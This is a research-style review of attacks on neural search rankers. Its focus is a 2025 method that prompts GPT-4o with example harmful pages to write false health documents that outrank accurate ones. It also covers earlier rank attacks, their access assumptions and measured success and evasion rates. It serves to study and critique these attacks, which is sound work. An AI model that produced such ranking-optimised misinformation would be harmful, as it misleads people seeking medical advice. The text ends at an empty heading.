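# Black-box transfer of LLM-generated adversarial text between model families, and the ranking functions it can fool

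## How rankers score text, and what they do not measure

In research on search engines, adversarial text is text that someone writes or alters to make a search system rank it higher than its content deserves. The older form is keyword stuffing, in which spammers repeat likely search words on a page. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made another form easy to produce, in which the LLM writes a whole page that is fluent and on topic but contains a false statement. The attacker usually has only black-box access to the models involved, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the internal calculations. How high such a page ranks depends on the ranker, or scoring function, which gives each pair of query and document a number. The search system lists its results in the order of those numbers.

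### The search pipeline and its rankers

Large search systems usually rank documents in two stages, according to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025). A fast and fairly rough ranker scans the whole collection, which may contain billions of documents, and returns a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate ranker then rescores only those. In a small example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the first stage fetches 100 candidates and the second keeps the best 10. A document that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so a false document often has to score well on two quite different functions.

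The simplest type of ranker matches words. BM25, the standard example, scores a document by adding up a weight for each query word it contains. Rare words get more weight, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula corrects for the document's length. BM25 does not match synonyms, so a page that uses "PCs" but never "computer" scores zero for the query "computer".

An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and the document separately into vectors, which are lists of numbers (typically 768 in models built on BERT, an early language model from Google). The score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Since a document's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all the document vectors in advance, which makes this type of retriever fast enough for the first stage.

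A cross-encoder takes the query and document as one joined text and outputs a single relevance score. Every word of the query can interact with every word of the document. This gives better rankings but requires a full run of the network for every pair, so cross-encoders work in the second stage. Those built on BERT accept about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. For longer documents, a common method is to cut the text into passages and give the document the score of its best passage, so one well-matched passage can give a long document a high score. Many cross-encoders are small by current standards. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) tested models with between 33 million and 770 million parameters.

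An LLM reranker takes a query and a short list of candidate documents and reorders the list. It may need only an instruction in the prompt, with no training for the task, although developers also fine-tune LLMs for it. Some versions score documents one at a time or compare them in pairs.

An LLM relevance judge takes a query and one passage and returns a grade. Researchers mostly use such judges to evaluate search systems, in place of paid human assessors. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a judge from Microsoft's Bing that grades passages from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer). Ranking whole search systems by these grades gave an order close to the one from human grades, with a Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.94, where 1 means identical orders. Agreement on individual passages was much weaker, with a Cohen's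 kappa between 0.31 and 0.37, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, though some of the human grades looked wrong on inspection. The literature review in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) finds a similar difference between whole systems and single passages. For adversarial text, the passage-level agreement is what matters, because the judge grades each false document as a single passage.

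### Fluency, measured as perplexity

Researchers usually put a number on fluency by way of perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, given the words before it. For a text of *N* words, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use the standard formula:

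$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

In an invented example, a model gives each word of "Ice cools the skin" a probability based on the words before it: 1/8 for "Ice", 1/4 for "cools", 1/2 for "the" and 1/4 for "skin". The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is about 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Replacing "skin" with an odd word that has a probability of only 1/64 doubles the perplexity to 8.

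The example uses words, but real models use tokens, and perplexity depends on which model is used to compute it. Huang and colleagues therefore measured it with a model from Meta's Llama family and checked part of the pattern with one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, and LLM-generated text generally does too, because an LLM writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability.

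### Semantic match

Semantic match is how close a document and a query are in meaning, whether or not the document is true. The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, which captures meaning only partly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the standard definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

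A ranker can score a false health page about as highly as a correct one. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker's *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* includes "put ice on a burn" as an example from its test set and, based on medical advice, classes the treatment as unhelpful. (TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) Suppose two first-aid pages of equal length answer the question directly, one in favour of ice and one against it, and use the words "ice" and "burn" about equally often. BM25 gives them nearly the same score, because the words that separate them, such as "never" or "avoid", are not in the query. An embedding retriever will probably place their vectors close together. The false page may even score slightly higher, since both it and the query present putting ice on burns as a thing to do.

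*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding medical papers that contradict a given statement. The embedding-based versions had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, where 1 means a correct document always comes first, and their vectors retained almost no trace of the negations. A version built on BM25 scored 0.750, but it also had a filter for phrases such as "no evidence of" and a separate model for detecting contradictions, so the improvement can't be attributed to word matching alone.

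### Relevance and correctness

A document is relevant if it bears on the query and helps to answer it, and correct if its answer is true. Most search evaluations record only relevance, but the health track records both. Its assessors judged separately how useful a page was, whether it was for or against the treatment, and how credible it seemed. Clarke and his co-organisers then compared the page's position with the medical advice and combined the results into a single scale from 12 down to −3. A useless page gets 0, and a useful but wrong page gets a negative score. The wrong pages that seem most credible get −3, though they would be near the top of a scale based on relevance alone.

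The track's organisers measured how closely each list of results matched an ideal ordering of the helpful pages and, separately, an ordering of the harmful ones. Plain BM25 scored 0.122 for helpful and 0.144 for harmful, so it matched the harmful ordering slightly more closely. Adding a neural reranker raised both scores, to 0.195 for helpful and 0.153 for harmful. The best systems reached about 0.298 for helpful and 0.040 for harmful, but only with knowledge from outside the ranker about what was true. People had rewritten each question to fit the right answer, and a further step reordered pages by their stance.

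*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested whether rankers built from LLMs keep the LLMs' factual knowledge. It compared 12 rankers, most of them embedding retrievers, with the LLMs they were built from. Each question offered four ways to continue a statement, one true and three with a single detail changed. The original LLMs chose the continuation with the lowest perplexity and were right 60–70% of the time. The embedding retrievers chose the one with the highest similarity, and most were right 25–35% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Rerankers did better in some cases but still scored well below the original LLMs. So perplexity carries some information about truth, at least when a capable model is used to measure it, and training for similarity seems to destroy much of that information. The test is harder than most searches, in which true and false pages differ by more than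 one detail, but its false continuations are fairly close to what a careful forger would write.

### What the labels in MS MARCO record

The training data explains much of this. Many rankers learn from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of about a million Bing questions and 8.8 million passages from web pages (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, *MS MARCO*, 2016). For each question, Bing supplied around ten passages. A human editor read them, wrote an answer, and marked the passages used, and those marks became the relevance labels. Editors had instructions to give correct information, but strictly from the passages in front of them, and *MS MARCO* reports that they sometimes struggled with unfamiliar subjects. If an editor used a passage that gave a clear but wrong answer, it received the same label as a correct one.

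Relevance supervision means training a ranker on labels of this kind. For an embedding retriever, a typical training step takes a query *q*, a passage *d*⁺ with a relevant label and several passages *d*⁻ without one, and adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,d_j^-)}}$$

where *s* is the ranker's score. The loss falls when the labelled passage scores higher relative to the others. Nothing in it refers to truth.

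The labels are incomplete even as a record of relevance. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) reports that each query normally has one passage marked relevant, and Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that other passages in the collection probably contain answers too. Developers often draw the *d*⁻ passages from those that BM25 ranks highly, which is where unmarked answers tend to be. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) used an LLM to look for relevant passages mislabeled as *d*⁻ and found that up to 56% of MS MARCO training pairs can contain them. A ranker may therefore learn to rank a relevant and correct passage lower because an editor used a different one.

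A ranker trained on passages marked relevant may also learn whatever else those passages have in common. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026), researchers attached a meaningless tag to many of the relevant training passages and found that neural retrievers can pick up such a signal regardless of the query. Real labels carry subtler signals. Huang and colleagues found that the passages marked relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, so a ranker may learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance.

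### The claim

A ranker that rewards fluency and semantic match but does not measure truth looks easy to fool with an LLM, which can write fluent text on any topic. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called few-shot adversarial prompting, in which the attacker gives an LLM a few existing harmful documents as examples and has it write a new one for a chosen query. According to Bigdeli and colleagues, prompting alone is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to access the LLM's internals or retrain it. They also claim that the attack transfers between families of language models, naming GPT and DeepSeek, and that it applies to any neural ranker whose scoring function is "sensitive to surface fluency and semantic alignment".

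The last part of the claim goes furthest beyond their evidence, because they tested two cross-encoders and two embedding retrievers but no LLM reranker or LLM relevance judge. To tell whether the claim covers a given ranker, someone would also first have to measure how strongly that ranker responds to fluency and to semantic match.

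## What "black-box" means when two models are involved

Few-shot adversarial prompting involves two models: the LLM that writes the false document (the writing model) and the ranker the attacker wants to fool (the target ranker). An attacker may have full access to one and very little to the other. For example, OpenAI's GPT models are closed, so an attacker can only prompt them, while anyone can download several of the rankers that researchers use as targets. The term "black-box" doesn't specify which model is closed, and papers on rank attacks use it for quite different situations.

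### Degrees of access

An attacker with white-box access has a model's weights and can compute gradients. For a ranker, the gradient gives the change in score that would follow if the vector for one word in the document moved slightly. The attacker can use it to estimate what any replacement word would do:

$$\Delta s \approx (v - x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x}\, s(q,d)$$

Here *x* is the vector of the current word, *v* is the vector of a possible replacement, and *s*(*q*, *d*) is the ranker's score. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary, so the attacker doesn't need to try them one at a time.

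An attacker without the weights can still send queries and see the results. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees each document's relevance score, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the order of the results, which is all a public search engine normally shows. Scores are more useful because they show whether an edit helped even when the document's rank has not changed.

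Ranked lists also let an attacker train a surrogate, a separate ranker that imitates the target. The attacker has access to the surrogate's weights and gradients, and hopes that text built to score well with the surrogate will also score well with the target. In the most restrictive setting, the attacker publishes the document without ever querying the target.

Access to the writing model varies similarly. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model or interfere with its choice of each word, while an attacker using a closed model can usually control only the prompt.

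### What the 2025 paper assumes

Bigdeli and colleagues write that few-shot adversarial prompting requires "no gradient access, fine-tuning, or internal instrumentation of the LLM". "The LLM" here is the model that writes the adversarial text, and the sentence does not mention the ranker.

Their formal setup assumes that the attacker has access to a target ranker that returns a score for each query and document. That would be score-based access, but the procedure doesn't use it. The LLM's output is the finished document, and the researchers use the ranker only afterwards, to measure whether the attack worked. The attack as they ran it therefore needs less access to the ranker than they assume.

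The attack does need documents that people have already identified as harmful, and in one version these must concern the same query. Bigdeli and colleagues took them from the TREC health collections.

The distinction matters because the paper's transfer claims are both based on black-box access to the LLM. The claim about model families is reasonable for the method, since a procedure that needs only a prompt can run on any LLM that accepts prompts, though some may write worse documents than others. The claim about rankers does not follow from black-box access to the LLM. A better argument would be that the procedure never uses the ranker, so an attacker can try the same document against any ranker. Whether the document ranks highly would still have to be measured.

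### Rank attacks from 2022 to 2024

The earlier attacks mostly date from when the usual target was a small cross-encoder built on BERT or a similar model. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, used full white-box access. They put a few placeholder tokens at the start of a document and used the gradient to replace them with tokens that raised the score. On average, three tokens were enough to lift a short passage from below 50th place into the top three. About half of the chosen tokens were words from the query, but "tornadoes" and "hurricane" also came up for many unrelated queries. Wang et al. accepted that the added text made no sense to a human reader because they also wanted to find out what biases the ranker had learned. Later papers call this attack Brittle-BERT.

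PRADA replaced words with synonyms. Wu and colleagues collected the target's rankings for a set of queries, trained a surrogate on them, and used the surrogate's gradients to find the words that most affected a document's score. For each of these words, they picked a synonym and queried the target again, keeping the change only if the document moved up. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the web pages they tried while changing 4.0% of the words. A version without the checks against the target succeeded with only 39.6%. That version also dropped the synonym requirement, so the checks may not explain the whole difference, but they probably mattered a good deal. Simply repeating query words worked on 93.1% of pages, but a spam detector caught 81–99% of those pages, depending on its threshold, and only 7–19% of PRADA's.

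Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, put more work into the surrogate, training it on about 2.7 million comparisons of which of two passages the target had ranked higher. The surrogate's top ten results overlapped with the target's by 77.0%. Two rankers with the surrogate's design that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 75.3%, so the imitation was about as close as anyone could expect. Their attack, PAT, used the surrogate's gradients to compose a short trigger phrase for the start of a passage, and a language model to keep the phrase fairly fluent. PAT raised the rank of nearly 98% of passages from the very bottom of a list of 1,000, and brought nearly 40% into the top 100.

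*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) presented IDEM, an attack in which the surrogate scored relevance and a separate model wrote the text. The writing model was BART, a small open language model, which generated up to 500 sentences per document, each at most 12 words long, to connect the query with the document. IDEM tried each sentence at every position and kept the combination with the best mix of coherence and relevance. It did not check whether the sentences were true or even sensible. In one example, a remark about children's shoes lifted a passage on baby carriers from 88th place to 9th.

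*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) modifies the embedding vectors of sentences. The attack moves a sentence's vector in small steps towards the vector of an anchor text, such as the query or the document that currently ranks first, and a second model turns the result back into words. A ranker then helps to select which sentence to insert and where, as in IDEM. The paper calls the attack "surrogate-agnostic" because this ranker is a generic one trained on public data, not an imitation of the target. The label is a little generous, because a stand-in for the target still selects the text and using the first-ranked document as an anchor requires at least one query to the target. EMPRA moved almost 96% of passages that had ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten.

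By the end of 2024, attacks were using LLMs to edit the text. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AttChain, which had GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 revise a page over five rounds. In each round the LLM wrote several versions, each borrowing from a different document that ranked above the page, and the version that the target ranked highest went into the next round. The attack could change at most 25 words in total. It used no surrogate and averaged 25 queries to the target, compared with 72.4 for IDEM, 74.8 for PAT and 218.4 for PRADA.

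The table lists the attacks as their authors first ran them.

| Attack | Text it changes | What produces the new text | Access to the target ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT (2022) | A few trigger tokens | The target's own gradients | Weights and gradients |
| PRADA (2022) | Single words, replaced by synonyms | A surrogate's gradients and a synonym search | Ranked lists, to train the surrogate and check each swap |
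| PAT (2022) | A trigger phrase at the start | A surrogate's gradients and an open language model | Ranked lists, to train the surrogate |
| IDEM (2023) | One inserted sentence | BART, prompted | Ranked lists, to train the surrogate (one version used none) |
| EMPRA (2024) | One inserted sentence | An embedding model and a model that turns vectors into text | At most the first-ranked document |
| AttChain (2024) | Up to 25 words across the page | GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, prompted | Ranked lists in every round |
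| Few-shot adversarial prompting (2025) | A whole new document | GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model, prompted | None during writing |

Other researchers have since run some of these attacks with different access to the target model. Chen and colleagues ran Brittle-BERT through a surrogate, which made it a black-box attack. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, turned PRADA into a white-box attack by giving it the target's real gradients, because they lacked the computing power to train a surrogate.

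More access does not always make an attack much stronger. Karmakar and colleagues also tested an attack that inserts a single word, chosen to represent the query. Putting the word at the start of the passage requires no access to the ranker, and it improved the rank in 57% of cases for both rankers they tested. Using gradients to choose the position raised this to 91% for a ranker built on BERT, but only to 65% for monoT5, a ranker built on Google's T5 model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, pasting the query at the top of a passage brought 86.9% of passages from 51st–100th place into the top ten, almost the same as IDEM's best result of 87.4%. But people noticed IDEM less. In a small test with 32 passages per method, human judges accepted as normal 64% of the IDEM passages, 36% of those with the query pasted on top, and 69% of untouched passages.

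### Editing a document and writing a new one

The six earlier attacks all edit an existing document. PRADA's goal is typical. For an original document *d*, the attacker looks for an edited version *d′* such that

$$\text{Rank}(q,d') < \text{Rank}(q,d) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(d,d') \ge \epsilon$$

where a lower rank number is better and the second condition keeps the edited text close to the original. Few-shot adversarial prompting has no original to stay close to. Its goal is a new document that scores higher than every helpful document for the query:

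$$s(q,d') > \max_{d \in D^{+}} s(q,d)$$

Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable. An edit that moves a page from 100th to 99th place counts as a success for PRADA. When Chen and colleagues ran PRADA with their best surrogate, it improved the rank of 77.9% of passages but brought only 3.5% into the top ten.

Rankers also fail in different ways in the two settings. Experiments on editing mostly promote passages from MS MARCO that rank low because they don't answer the query well, so a ranker that places them near the top has overestimated their relevance. A new document can address the query from its first sentence, so if it ranks highly, the ranker may have estimated its relevance correctly, and the harm comes from the false answer it contains.

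An attacker who edits an existing document already has the message on the page. Heavy rewriting can damage that message, and *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AttChain for this. If the LLM writes a new document, it has to supply the false claim itself and may write something accurate instead.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an open LLM on misleading pages and publishes its output without querying the target ranker. Under Bigdeli and colleagues' 2025 description, this is not a black-box attack, because it involves fine-tuning. But it looks the same to the search engine's operator as an attack that only uses prompts. In both cases, the attacker has no access to the ranker, and there are no suspicious queries for the operator to notice. Fine-tuning does make the method somewhat less portable, because it can't be used with an LLM that accepts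 only prompts.

An attacker who prompts a closed LLM and checks each draft against the live ranker has black-box access to both models. AttChain with GPT-3.5 is an attack of this type. The checks can make a large difference even though they reveal nothing about the ranker's internals. If each draft has a probability *p* of reaching the top ten, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts gets there is

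$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.1, an invented figure, a single draft succeeds 10% of the time, while the best of 25 independent drafts succeeds about 93% of the time. Drafts of the same page are not independent, so the gain from selection alone would be smaller. Still, a success rate obtained this way applies to text selected for one ranker, and is weak evidence of how that text would do with another.

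*Led to Mislead* describes this much querying as unrealistic, given rate limits and costs. Its attack uses the target's rankings to fine-tune an LLM in advance. According to the paper, the attack then needs no further access to the target. But the published procedure for using the fine-tuned LLM still scores each draft with a ranker.

The hardest case to classify is one where the attacker tunes the text on a public ranker that resembles the target. The attacker never queries the target but has to know or guess what it is like. Chen and colleagues measured how much the resemblance matters by running several attacks with three surrogate rankers. They trained two on the target's rankings and the third on Natural Questions, a public dataset of Google searches answered from Wikipedia. The last three columns show the share of passages that each attack moved from places 51–100 into the top ten.

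| Training data for the surrogate | Overlap with the target's top ten | Brittle-BERT | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's rankings for 6,837 queries | 73.1% | 81.3% | 30.6% | 87.4% |
| Target's rankings for 200 queries | 41.0% | 33.2% | 8.5% | 74.8% |
| Natural Questions only | 27.3% | 43.4% | 2.7% | 65.3% |

Brittle-BERT and PAT, which build their text from the surrogate's gradients, lost much more than IDEM, which uses the surrogate only to choose among sentences BART wrote. This fits the idea that an attack depends less on knowledge of the target when a language model writes the text. But the overlap in the top ten doesn't fully explain the results, since Brittle-BERT did better with the third surrogate than with the second.

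In many of these experiments, the target was a public model. PAT, IDEM and EMPRA all attacked the same small cross-encoder, which anyone can download. A real attacker facing a search system that used it could skip the surrogate and compute the gradients directly, so these studies were black-box only because the researchers chose not to use that access. In 2025, Bigdeli and colleagues attacked two cross-encoders that are also public and two embedding retrievers that are closed OpenAI models. However, OpenAI sells access to the embeddings, so a customer can compute the similarity between any query and any draft. An attacker who knows that a search system relies on one of these models can therefore test as many drafts as they can pay for without querying the search system.

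## Writing high-ranking false documents by prompting alone

Few-shot adversarial prompting depends on in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In this attack, the examples are harmful web pages. Bigdeli and colleagues published their study of the attack in December 2025 at SIGIR-AP, an information retrieval conference in Xi'an, China. The anonymous version submitted for review had a different title, *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, and a shorter abstract, but the same design and results.

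### The method

Each example in the prompt consists of a search query and a page that human assessors marked as harmful for that query. The new document should read as if a person wrote it, stay on topic while containing something false or misleading, and outscore every helpful page. Bigdeli and colleagues express the last requirement as

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{s(q,d') > \max_{d \in D^{+}} s(q,d)\right\}\right]$$

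where *d′* is the new document, *D*⁺ is the set of helpful pages, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation averages over the random choices the LLM makes as it writes. *L*(*q*) is therefore the probability that a newly written document beats all the helpful pages. The paper calls it a loss, although the attacker wants it to be high.

In the same-query variant, the examples are harmful pages about the target query, so misinformation on that question must already exist. In the other-query variant, the examples are about unrelated questions, so the LLM can imitate their tone and structure but has to supply new content. An attacker could use this variant on a question that has no misinformation yet.

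The paper describes the examples as a kind of Bayesian prior. They make the LLM more likely to write documents like them and less likely to write what it would normally write for the query. In the paper's description, neither variant tells the LLM which answer is false, so the LLM has to infer from the examples that the document should mislead, then work out which answer to the new question would do so.

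### The health questions

Bigdeli and colleagues needed labels for correctness as well as relevance, so they used the collections from two years of TREC's Health Misinformation Track. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, 2020) describes the first collection. Its questions all concern COVID-19, and its pages are news articles from the first four months of 2020.

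The 2021 collection covers medical treatments in general and has over a billion English web pages, crawled in April 2019. Clarke and colleagues wrote 50 questions for it, half about helpful treatments and half about unhelpful ones. A harmful page may therefore recommend a useless treatment or discourage an effective one. The assessors had time to judge pages for only 35 of the questions.

The attack study kept only questions with at least one helpful and one harmful page, which left 22 of 46 questions from 2020 and 27 of 35 from 2021. For each question, the researchers took up to ten helpful pages, which were correct and credible, and up to ten harmful pages, which were wrong but judged credible by the assessors. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) reused the material in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* and report averages of 8.8 helpful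 and 5.5 harmful pages per question for 2020, and 8.5 and 6.5 for 2021.

The main writing model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. With each method, it generated one false document for every helpful page, for a total of 193 documents for 2020 and 229 for 2021. The other-query variant used three examples, and the same-query variant used up to three, depending on how many harmful pages existed.

Four rankers then scored the false documents and the human-written pages: the cross-encoders MonoBERT and MonoT5, and OpenAI's embedding models text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small, which the researchers used without further training. Each query combined the short search phrase with the full question. Each long text received the score of its highest-scoring 512-token passage.

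### Help-defeat rate

The study's main measure is the help-defeat rate, which is the share of helpful pages that a false document outranks. For *n* helpful pages *d*₁⁺ to *d*ₙ⁺, it is

$$\text{HDR}(q,d') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s(q,d') > s(q,d_i^{+})\}$$

The researchers averaged this rate over all the false documents that a method produced. Suppose a query has four helpful pages with scores of 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.81. A false document with a score of 0.79 ranks above three of them, for a rate of 75%, and a second with a score of 0.85 ranks above all four, for 100%. The mean is 87.5%, but only the second document meets the formal goal of ranking above every helpful page.

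So the measure is easier to satisfy than the goal, and the gap can be large. If a query has ten helpful pages and every false document beats exactly nine of them, the mean help-defeat rate is 90% and no document meets the goal. A very high mean does guarantee some successes. With at most ten helpful pages per query, a document that misses the goal has a rate of at most 90%. If a share *p* of documents meet the goal, the mean rate *m* can be at most *p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), and therefore

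$$p \ge 10m - 9$$

The highest mean that the paper's text gives for the other-query variant with GPT-4o is 97.2%, which implies that between 72% and 97% of the documents beat every helpful page. Bigdeli and colleagues give the variant's average across rankers as 90% in their introduction and 93.2% in their results. If the average is 93.2%, at least 32% of the documents beat every helpful page, but if it is 90%, possibly none did.

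If the attack has no effect, the mean rate should be about 50%, as it would be if the false documents' scores came from the same distribution as the helpful pages' scores. A method with a rate under 50% produces documents that usually rank below accurate pages.

### Results with GPT-4o

The researchers compared the two variants with four simpler ways of getting false text from an LLM. Two reworded a known harmful page, the rewriter to make it more deceptive and the paraphraser to make it harder to recognise. A third, fact inversion, reversed the factual claims in a helpful page. The fourth, which the paper calls the Liar attack, gave GPT-4o only the query, its description and the position to argue for.

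| Method | What GPT-4o had to work from | Mean help-defeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter and paraphraser | A harmful page on the same query | Often below 50% |
| Fact inversion | A helpful page on the same query | 59–72% |
| Liar | The query, its description and a false position | Up to 99.2% |
| Few-shot, same query | Up to three harmful pages on the same query | About as high as Liar |
| Few-shot, other queries | Three harmful pages on unrelated queries | Up to 96.4% (2020) and 97.2% (2021) |

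The 96.4% and 99.2% rates both come from text-embedding-3-small on the 2020 questions, and the 97.2% rate comes from MonoT5 on the 2021 questions, so high rates occurred with more than one type of ranker. A smaller DeepSeek model wrote documents that ranked about as high, but fewer of them expressed the false position.

### What puts the documents near the top

Bigdeli and colleagues credit the examples for much of the attack's success. But in the Liar baseline, GPT-4o wrote documents without examples and they ranked as high or slightly higher, so the examples can't explain the high rankings.

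The researchers also ran the other-query variant with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 examples. The help-defeat rate rose up to about five examples and then levelled off, settling at 94–98% for all four rankers on the 2021 questions. They conclude that five examples are generally enough. However, the series starts at one example, so it shows only that five work better than one, which does not contradict the previous finding. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that an LLM given a single example stays too close to that page's subject or style, and further examples correct this.

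Liar also tells GPT-4o which position to take, so comparing it with the few-shot variants doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. A version with both the examples and the stated position would separate the two effects. Either way, an attacker who wants a high rank from these four rankers needs only a query, a position and an LLM that will comply, not a collection of harmful pages.

The rewriter and paraphraser results suggest that fluency alone is not enough for a high rank. The same GPT-4o wrote these documents, presumably fluently, yet they often ranked below most of the helpful pages, and in many cases below the human-written harmful pages.

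Fluency may still have some effect. The study reports no perplexity figures, so how much the rewording changed fluency is unknown. Paraphrasing may also have removed query words that had helped the original rank. Some rankers prefer LLM-written text to human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. This bias could have been present here but too weak to make up for a poorer match with the query.

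Fact inversion falls between the two extremes. An inverted page covers the same subject as the accurate page it came from and probably keeps much of its structure. A ranker that does not assess accuracy should score the two about equally, for a mean rate near 50%. The actual rates of 59–72% suggest that reversing the facts lowered the documents' scores little or not at all, and that GPT-4o's version had a modest advantage, possibly because of smoother prose or a tighter focus on the query.

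In all the methods that scored above 90%, GPT-4o wrote a new document for the target query. Such a document can address the query throughout, whereas a paraphrased page keeps the focus of its original, which may have dealt with the treatment only in passing. The most likely explanation for the results is therefore that these rankers favor text written to address the query, and fluency may also help. The study didn't vary the two separately, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

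The conditions also favoured a close match, because Liar received the same query and description as the rankers. An attacker on the open web has to guess how people will word their searches, and the study did not test how well the documents rank for other wordings of the same question.

### How many of the documents are false

The help-defeat rate includes documents that rank highly but don't express the false position the attacker wanted. To count these, Bigdeli and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify each document's position. On the 2021 questions, stance alignment (the share of documents that express the intended position) was 98.7% for the same-query variant and 85.2% for the other-query variant. On the COVID-19 questions, it fell to 67.9% for the other-query variant. Liar, which states the position outright, had near-perfect alignment.

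About a third of the other-query documents on COVID-19 were therefore failures for the attacker, even if they outranked every helpful page. GPT-4o's safety training may partly explain this. Amirshahi and colleagues found that LLMs resist misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, and suspect that developers trained them to do so. An LLM that has to guess the false position from unrelated examples can also easily write something accurate.

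The researchers also asked GPT-4o to flag documents that looked adversarial. The examples appear to help on this test. With the other-query variant, 82.9% of documents passed unflagged in 2020 and 94.3% in 2021, compared with below 50% and 83.4% for Liar. The paper concludes that the other-query variant offers the best balance of rank, false content and evasion.

Part of that advantage may come from the documents that weren't false, since accurate documents contain less for a detector to flag. In 2021, 14.8% of the other-query documents did not express the false position. If all of those passed, 94.3 − 14.8 = 79.5% of the documents were both false and unflagged, compared with about 83% for Liar, whose documents were nearly all false. So the examples may not have helped with evasion at all for general health questions. For COVID-19, the same calculation gives at least 50.8% for the other-query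 variant and less than 50% for Liar, so the examples still gave some advantage there, though perhaps a small one.

A separate study by Amirshahi and colleagues provides some evidence of how misleading the documents are. They gave chatbots a health question with a single page or document and checked whether the answer agreed with the medical evidence. On the 27 questions from 2021, in their neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 88.9% of the time with nothing to read, 98.2% with a helpful page, and 37.7% with a human-written harmful page. Of all the types of text, Liar's documents led to the fewest correct answers across the chatbots, which fits Liar's high stance alignment. Liar, the simplest method, therefore matched the others on rank and reduced chatbot accuracy the most.

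### Whether the rankers made a mistake

A sceptic could object that the rankers did what their developers trained them to do, which is to find text that addresses the query. TREC's (2021) instructions to its assessors support this objection. They define a very useful page as one that specifically addresses the question, even if the assessor thinks the information is wrong or could harm the reader. This is because people who search for medical advice often don't recognise misinformation and so find it useful. By this standard, a clear but false answer deserves the highest usefulness grade, and ranking it first matches the human assessors' judgments.

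The objection is stronger because the 2021 set of helpful pages could include pages with preference grades of 9 and 11, which the assessors considered useful but not very useful. According to the instructions, such a page does not specifically say how well the treatment works for the condition. A false document that does is more useful in TREC's sense, so a good relevance ranker should place it higher. This may be why some of the attack's documents outranked accurate pages.

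Clarke and colleagues take a different view of what a search system is for. In health search, they consider incorrect pages harmful "and not merely non-relevant". Someone who asks whether to put ice on a burn is about to treat the burn, so if the first result is wrong, the system has failed that person, even if every component worked as its developers intended. It also matters little to an attacker whether the weakness is a bug or a known limitation.

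The objection is right about the individual ranker, whose score may contain no error, but the reply is right about the search system as a whole. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate model of relevance would not lower the rank of these documents and might raise it.

Relevance doesn't obviously explain the size of the effect, though. The helpful pages are relevant too, and if the two were equally relevant, each should outrank the other about 50% of the time. The results were far from that. Either GPT-4o's documents address the query more directly than ordinary web pages do, or the rankers respond to something else in LLM-written text.

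### What the experiment left out

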